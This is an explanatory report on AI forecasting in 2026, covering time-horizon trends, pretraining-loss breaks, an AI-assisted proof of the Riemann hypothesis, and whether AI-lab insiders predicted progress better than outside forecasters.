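| 2,000 hours | 66 months | 38 months | 20 months |

The new figures imply a month-long horizon in mid-2027 and a year-long one in mid-2028. They also allow a rough test of the formula. Going from 3 hours to 40 should have taken 15 months if the horizon doubled every four months, or 26 months if it doubled every seven. It took about a year, so a forecaster who had chosen the four-month doubling time in autumn 2025 would have been nearly right. METR changed its tasks in between, which makes the comparison less exact.

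She would have had to choose the shorter doubling time from noisy data. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period for its first set of tasks, and 165 days from 2023 onwards. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. A doubling time of 196 days puts the 2,000-hour target about 19 months later than one of 135 days.

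The target is as uncertain as the doubling time. With a 3-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, raising the target from a month to a year adds 14 months to the wait. Keeping the target at a month and slowing the doubling time to seven months adds 17. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters less as the horizon approaches the target, because fewer doublings remain. Uncertainty about the target still matters as much, and more years of good trend data can't reduce it. From a 40-hour horizon, slowing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months adds only 7 months to the wait for a month-long horizon, while raising the target to a year still adds 13.

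Nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. Faisal reports that in the November update the models still did worse than people on work that depends on judgement. If AGI has to be good at such work, an AI could reach a one-year horizon on METR's tasks without being close to AGI.

METR is also running out of difficult tasks. In January 2026 it said that even its revised set had relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. It had added much longer tasks by November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". Forecasters may therefore know the current horizon less precisely at the time it matters most.

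### How one group's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, uses time horizons to forecast the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. The model they published at the end of 2025 gave dates about three years later than *AI 2027* had. The main reason was that they had come to expect less help from AI in doing AI research before coding was fully automated. Since then their dates have moved earlier:

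| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder: median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: median November 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers: likely in 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the move between August and November was larger than it looks.

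Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April. New models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple formula, that second change alone takes about six months off the wait. His median moved by about a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the shift came from moving the target. (The group's full model is more complicated than the formula, so the share is only approximate.)

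By August, Lifland and colleagues had doubts about the method. They wrote that they didn't know which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They added that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings should speed up, which can lead to very different forecasts. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a 2,000-hour horizon is 16 months away, compared with 20 if every doubling takes 3.6 months. A horizon of 200,000 hours, or a century of work, is 26 months away instead of 44. With the speedup, every horizon is less than 36 months away, because the doubling times never add up to more than that.

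The group therefore added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The gain is uplift minus 1, so it is 1 when they work twice as fast. The forecasters estimate how often the gain doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect from an automated coder. This target is easier to interpret, but the starting point is uncertain. Even METR's upper estimate of present uplift, 1.2, is almost four doublings of the gain below the Anthropic staff's average of 4, since the gains are 0.2 and 3.

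The November change didn't come from either trend. After METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and called it very unexpected. They had lengthened their forecast a year earlier because they doubted that AI would help researchers so much so soon.

### A trend that broke

Companies first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and later train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is its average penalty under the logarithmic score, which can also be used to grade human forecasters. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

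In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI. In a analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

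Extending the earlier trend would have given a date years too late. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the old rate, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 in early 2030, almost seven years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it did so in 2026.

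People disagree about why the line bent. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the obvious explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the loss fell more slowly than research advanced during the slow period, and faster than research advanced during the fast one. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, the loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year on average, about twice the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data and that it may not have corrected for a change in how its models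 split text.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of explanation. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate, about a year and a half at the average rate, and under six months at the new one.

Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't give the date of a particular ability. Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. That stage can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026) points out in *The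 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If other models are similar, a forecaster who followed only the loss would miss about half the progress.

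### What a change of rate does to a date

Epoch AI found that the best score on the capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as o3. Companies train these models with much more reinforcement learning, and the models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test, and suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for its unusual conditions, which include only five attempts and no outside tools.

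The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in the trend was a break at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. If nostalgebraist is right that both companies were getting the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's recent speed-up may be weaker evidence than it seems that AI is accelerating its own development. One speed-up at each company also wouldn't support a forecast that each doubling will come faster than the last, because that requires continuing acceleration.

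By contrast, Cotra thinks better AI is now speeding up the research that produces it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If this compounds, she thinks, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also notes that each improvement to the algorithms takes more work to find than the last, which counteracts the speedup. Her model from six years earlier gave a median date in the 2050s and treated algorithmic progress as a steady trend.

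How much damage a break does depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If a trend puts an event *T* years away and the rate is multiplied by *r* after *a* years, the event comes after

*a* + (*T* − *a*)/*r*

years. Suppose the rate doubles after one year. A forecast of two years becomes one and a half, which is still useful. A forecast of thirty years becomes fifteen and a half. If the rate halves instead, thirty years becomes 59. This helps explain why the AI Digest's readers could do well on benchmarks a year ahead even though progress had recently sped up, while Cotra's inputs led her to a date decades away that few forecasters now believe.

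A forecaster can allow for breaks in a trend without knowing what will cause them. Suppose a trend points to an event ten years away. The trend can change speed only once, with a 10% chance each year until it does, and its speed is equally likely to double or halve. The median forecast is still ten years, but the 80% interval runs from about 6 years to about 18. Someone who trusted the trend completely would give the same median with no interval.

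The 10% is a guess based on very few cases. Alexander counts two bends in AI trends before 2026, one around 2010, when companies and researchers began to use much more computing for training, and one in 2024. That is about one every eight years since 2010. Both were accelerations, as was the change in OpenAI's loss, but a trend that depends on spending could also slow sharply if investors stopped paying for larger data centres.

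## How much warning came before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is a good test of forecasting because it has a definite date and many people had recorded forecasts.

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, apart from some "trivial" zeros that mathematicians already understood. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how several independent checkers accepted the proof and confirmed that it proves the standard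 statement.

### The forecasts on record

Most of the earlier forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture.

The questions differ in what they count. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication "in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal". Alpöge guided Claude and has published no paper, so his proof doesn't settle that question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist with one. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* sets no deadline, while a question listed by Metaculus (2021),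 "When will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved?", allows human solvers too. The prediction market Manifold hosted *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and "AI program resolves Riemann Hypothesis before 2035", which Coinrithm reproduces. The Metaculus dates for the hypothesis itself come from *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

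| Recorded | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Metaculus, 225 people | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 40% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, in Todd | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
| 2025 | Expert panel | AI solves or substantially assists with one by 2040 | 60% |
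| 2025 | Todd | AI solves one by December 2027 | 7% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, 61 people | Anyone solves the next one | Median July 2030 |
| June 2026 | Manifold, 85 people | AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 42% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, in Mowshowitz | Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
| Just before the announcement | Metaculus, in Mowshowitz | Riemann hypothesis | About 2035 |

Most of the Millennium questions resolved yes two months before the Riemann proof, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. The panel's 60% forecast scored well, with a Brier penalty of 0.16, but it would have scored the same if the solution had come in 2039. Todd's penalty was 0.86. He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

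According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd doesn't report a probability for Schmidt's forecast, so it can't be scored against the others, but Schmidt was clearly closer than Marcus.

Mathematicians also expected a longer wait. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

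One older forecast looks much better. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed to new predictions well before the Navier–Stokes solution, and its 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. But the 61 forecasters on the later Metaculus question, which covered nearly the same event, gave only a 25% chance of a solution by March 2028.

Some of the Metaculus forecasts were also out of date. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so the crowd's real opinion in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though "not anything like 2026". Questions with few forecasters are even less reliable. In October 2025, the median forecast from twelve people for a disproof of the Navier–Stokes conjecture was 2081, and OpenAI found one eleven months later. The median for the question about an AI operating independently went from December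 2033 with 14 forecasters to December 2035 with 17, possibly because of the three new people.

### When the route became visible

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic's staff had also asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself, but it quickly gave up. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the full hypothesis. He was judging the methods he could see, as Rutherford had with proton beams. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had found another method.

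The first public sign of a route to a proof came on October 6, when OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all have real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says these real parts all equal ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that they all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, AI had proved that none is above 7/8.

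The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

In March, Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, but it connected old ones in a way nobody had expected. Within six days, Thorner had used an AI system called AxiomProver to extend the strategy to a wider family of functions (*A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, 2026). Still, nobody had shown how to get from 7/8 to ½.

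Alpöge's timeline also begins on October 6, but with a less famous part of OpenAI's release. By his account, OpenAI had quietly included an argument even though another gave a strictly stronger result. He recognized the weaker argument as a stripped-down form of Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Stepanov's method uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, meaning roughly that they equal zero many times over at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and the weaker argument didn't use it.

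On October 19, Alpöge obtained a new proof of a known theorem, the counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. He says this convinced him that the hypothesis itself would be proved, given enough sleepless nights. On October 20 he switched for good to working directly with the primes. The decisive idea, which he credits to Claude, was to imitate multiplicity with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. He and Claude had the proof of the hypothesis by November 16.

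One person saw a route to the proof about four weeks before it was completed. The Wrights had a little over a year between seeing a route and flying, and the physicists who built the first reactor had nearly four years. Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, which may make the path look straighter than it was. But the timeline covers only 41 days, so hindsight can't have shifted the date when the route was seen by much. As a student, Alpöge had planned to wait decades before attempting the problem.

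On the evening of November 19, someone at a dinner in California asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how much longer AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and mentioned the quasi-Riemann result. He didn't offer a date, but he was right to doubt the guess of several years, because Alpöge had finished three days earlier.

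Other experts couldn't see the route even after the announcement. One said the "only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization", according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics. The proof's original length was also misleading. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days.

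A forecaster who waited for a visible route to this proof would have had at most a few weeks' notice, and only if they knew what Alpöge knew. The Navier–Stokes solution came with even less warning. OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, and announced a solution on September 8. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents. If AI can finish a proof within days or weeks of someone finding the right approach, forecasts made only after that point will usually come too late to help anyone prepare.

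### A sharp rise in the rate

A forecaster who couldn't see a route to a proof could still count how often famous problems were being solved. They used to be solved slowly. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The time to resolution fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, which means an open conjecture had a constant chance of about 0.7% a year of being resolved. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort this figure. For example, conjectures that were settled quickly may never have become famous enough for Wikipedia.

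The figure fits the Millennium problems well, though. It predicts that about one of the seven would be solved between 2000 and 2025, and one was. It also implies that almost a third of such conjectures would stay open for 167 years, as the Riemann hypothesis did, so that wait looks fairly ordinary.

The first signs of faster progress came early in 2026. By April, AI models had solved over half of the First Proof problems, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compares to finishing graduate school. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Navier–Stokes followed in September, and Scientific American noted that it was only the second Millennium problem to be solved.

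On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The paper estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. A month earlier, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. The problems weren't equally hard, but the drop in cost suggested that many more results would follow.

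djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI Impacts' old rate would have resolved about 21 of 100 problems in those 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's count, but only about a third of a problem in six months. The new rate was therefore about ninety times the old one.

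djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI was therefore not solving only the problems that a counterexample could settle. It may still have solved easier problems first in some other sense, and few people would have called the Riemann hypothesis easy.

### What a forecaster could have said in October

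Suppose a forecaster in early October had known djbinder's rate and had treated the Riemann hypothesis as a typical leading problem. At that rate, 32% of problems are solved in six months and half in about 11 months, so her median date for a proof would have been the end of August 2027, about eight years before the Metaculus date. But she would have given only a 9% chance of a proof by November 20. If she had thought the hypothesis one-fifth as likely as a typical leading problem to be solved in any given month, her median would have moved to spring 2031, and the probability she gave to a proof by November 20 would have dropped to about 2%.

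| Assumption in early October 2026 | Median date | Chance of a proof by November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Old base rate | 2126 | 0.09% |
| djbinder's rate | August 2027 | 9% |
| One-fifth of djbinder's rate | Spring 2031 | 2% |

This forecaster has an unfair advantage because djbinder's count includes results from after early October, among them the Riemann proof. But some of the evidence was available in time. On October 10, Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of 500 leading problems, as ranked by AI models.

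These numbers support the moderate version of the claim. Nobody without Alpöge's knowledge could have justified predicting a proof in November 2026, since even the most favourable assumption gives it a 9% chance of coming so soon. But the numbers count against the strong version, because a forecaster who noticed the new rate would have given the outcome at least twenty times the probability that the old base rate gave it.

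Real forecasters adjusted for some of the change, but not enough. In November 2026 the median forecast was 2035, which implies a hazard of about 8% a year, more than ten times the old rate. The superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, while the old rate implies only 2%, even with six problems open and half a year to go.

Claude did much worse. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The old base rate gives almost the same probability, about 0.08%, so Claude ignored everything that had happened in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest error was missing the hint in the question, since someone who asks about such a proof may have heard that one exists.

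Within about a week of the announcement, the price of a bet on the prediction market Kalshi that someone would resolve the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was already too low. A sound forecast that starts at 5% should reach 50% at most one time in ten.

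The new price is close to the 57% chance that djbinder's rate would give a typical leading problem of being solved by the end of 2027. But P versus NP probably isn't typical, and Aaronson, who works in the field, calls it the "Final Boss". At one-fifth of djbinder's rate, the chance would be about 16%. It is also unclear why the Riemann proof should have changed the price so much. Ideas from number theory may not help with P versus NP, so traders learned mainly that AI had become very good at mathematics. They could have learned much of that from the October results.

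### What one proof can show

The Riemann proof attracts attention partly because it came so early, like the flight that followed Wilbur Wright's fifty-year forecast. Four Millennium problems are still open, and people who gave late dates for those may yet be right. This selection effect is less of a worry here than with the aviation stories, though, because people had already chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a test. Yudkowsky calls it the mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as an example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

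The timing also depended on particular people. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. If OpenAI had left the weaker argument out of its release, or Alpöge hadn't recognized what it was, the proof might have come months later. Accidents like these can determine when a single problem is solved, though their effects largely cancel out across a hundred problems.

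The blogger Persiflage doesn't say which problem AI will solve next, but expects many results of similar significance if AI improves over the next year as much as it did over the last. Forecasters can test that prediction by the end of 2027.

AGI is harder to forecast this way. Mathematics has hundreds of open problems with precise statements, and computers can check the proofs, so a rise in the rate at which problems are solved shows up within months. For AGI, forecasters would have to choose which achievements to count and argue that these lead to AGI. Proofs may be a poor choice because, as Williams points out, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to produce a podcast.

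## Do people inside the laboratories see breakthroughs coming sooner?

By late October 2026 Alpöge expected to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while Metaculus forecasters still put a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky had argued in his 2017 essay that such gaps are normal, because "progress is driven by peak knowledge, not average knowledge". A breakthrough comes when the best-informed group works out the last step, and others, who know less, may still not see how it could be done. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi knew it was close, but a physicist outside the project could easily have thought it was decades away.

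If Yudkowsky is right, people inside the leading AI companies should be better than outsiders at forecasting the next few months, and their advantage should shrink as they forecast further ahead. Suppose a company tests its models three months before anyone else sees them. Those three months are half the wait for an advance six months away, but only 2.5% of the wait for one ten years away.

Outsiders would probably also struggle to tell which insiders to believe. Yudkowsky wrote that if a few people could predict the timing, nobody else would know to listen to them instead of the "Excited Futurists" or the "Sober Skeptics".

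One early reply to the essay objected that outsiders learn something from hearing nothing. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that some company is close to AGI, and that half of such companies would leak signs of it. If she sees no signs, her probability should fall to 11%. That drop is small, and it would be smaller if she thought companies were better at keeping secrets.

### What company leaders predicted

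The heads of AI companies see unreleased models, so their public predictions are a rough test of whether insiders forecast better than outsiders. Two examples are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | Missed |
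| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Missed by most definitions |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Disputed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things is "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | Missed for all code, disputed for Anthropic's |

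People have argued most about the prediction on code. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) puts AI's share of new code at over 30% at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft, so the prediction failed if Amodei meant all code. In the autumn of 2025 he said it was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and several companies it works with. Some readers thought he had meant Anthropic from the start, though he hadn't said so. But according to Intelligibberish, he later clarified that AI had assisted with 70% to 80% of Anthropic's code. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) still gave Anthropic's own figure as 80%. So even if he meant only Anthropic, the prediction was probably late, but not by much.

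Amodei's forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans has more than a year left. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. That makes 2026 look too early for the forecast to come true, but it doesn't rule out 2027.

Musk's robotaxi forecast was worse. Tesla first carried paying passengers in June 2025, in part of Austin and with an employee in each car. Musk also moved his date for AI smarter than any human from 2025 to 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). By late 2026 AI was outdoing mathematicians on some famous problems but was still far from being able to organize a wedding, so anyone scoring the new date must first decide what "smarter" means.

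Altman's prediction is the hardest to judge, partly because he said only that it "may" happen. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that programmers could leave to do significant projects by itself. So agents arguably joined one profession, programming, in the last weeks of 2025.

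AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is stricter and marks Altman's prediction as missed. Of the 11 forecasts it tracks, five have been settled, and only one of those came true. That was a bet by Yudkowsky, who works at none of the AI companies, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and winning the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought the event more likely than his opponent did.

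Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Google, was also wrong in 2016 when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about image recognition, but the demand for radiologists also depends on what else they do and how hospitals use them.

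Todd thinks the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who assumed their "six months" meant six to 18 months would have done well. Intelligibberish puts the usual delay at two to three years, but its examples include robotaxis, which need far more than a capable model.

A forecast of six months for something that took 18 is still off by a factor of three. The lab leaders probably did better than the expert panel that expected AI to need five years to reach a programming score it reached within weeks. It is less clear that they did better than the AI Digest's readers, who had no inside access but whose forecasts, Epoch AI found, were close on most of the 2025 benchmarks.

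Todd's correction also doesn't help much with longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei's forecast of "2026-2027" meant a wait of one to three years. If the true wait could be up to three times as long, the range runs from the start of 2026 to the end of 2033.

### Why a well-informed person may still mislead

Company leaders also have a financial reason to give early dates. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as building AI that improves itself. Investors who think such AI is close should be willing to pay more for the shares.

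Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance that AGI is less than two years away, and a company's leader would say it is that close 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it weren't. If he says so, her probability should rise only to 27%. If he says AGI is further off, it should drop to 6%, because he has admitted something against his interest.

Company leaders may also be sincere but unrepresentative. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2025) that academics and company leaders might differ simply because of the attitudes they held when they chose their careers. Someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to join a company trying to build it.

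But the incentive doesn't always favour early dates. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. A company that has promised extra precautions at a factor of two has a reason to report a lower number, even if it also has a reason to excite investors.

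Leaders with inside access still disagree about timelines. AI Forecast Ledger also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as expecting AGI in five to ten years, and Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, as expecting human-level AI in about a decade. Both had access to unreleased models, as Amodei did. An outsider who trusts insiders still has to choose which one to believe, and can't check the private evidence behind any of their dates.

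### What outside assessors can now see

Outsiders have recently also been able to rely on an assessor who has worked inside a laboratory. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers, and took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

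The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR said the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

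METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

This is good evidence that insiders could see something outsiders couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once without a lasting change of pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the unreleased models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows AI progress closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Cotra as saying that the report, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most external researchers had projected.

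Some of the information was already public, though. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz finds it odd that METR's report surprised so many people, since insiders had long said publicly that their private information pointed to short timelines. But outsiders had also heard insiders promise robotaxis and AI smarter than any human, and they had no reliable way to distinguish the sound warning from those promises.

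METR's report only partly solves that problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but METR at least has no shares to sell. (OpenAI gave outsiders another kind of inside evidence that month by publishing its pretraining loss.)

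METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's with significant uncertainty. So in 2026 even the best-informed people were unsure how fast AI was progressing at the time, which is easier to know than when AGI will arrive.

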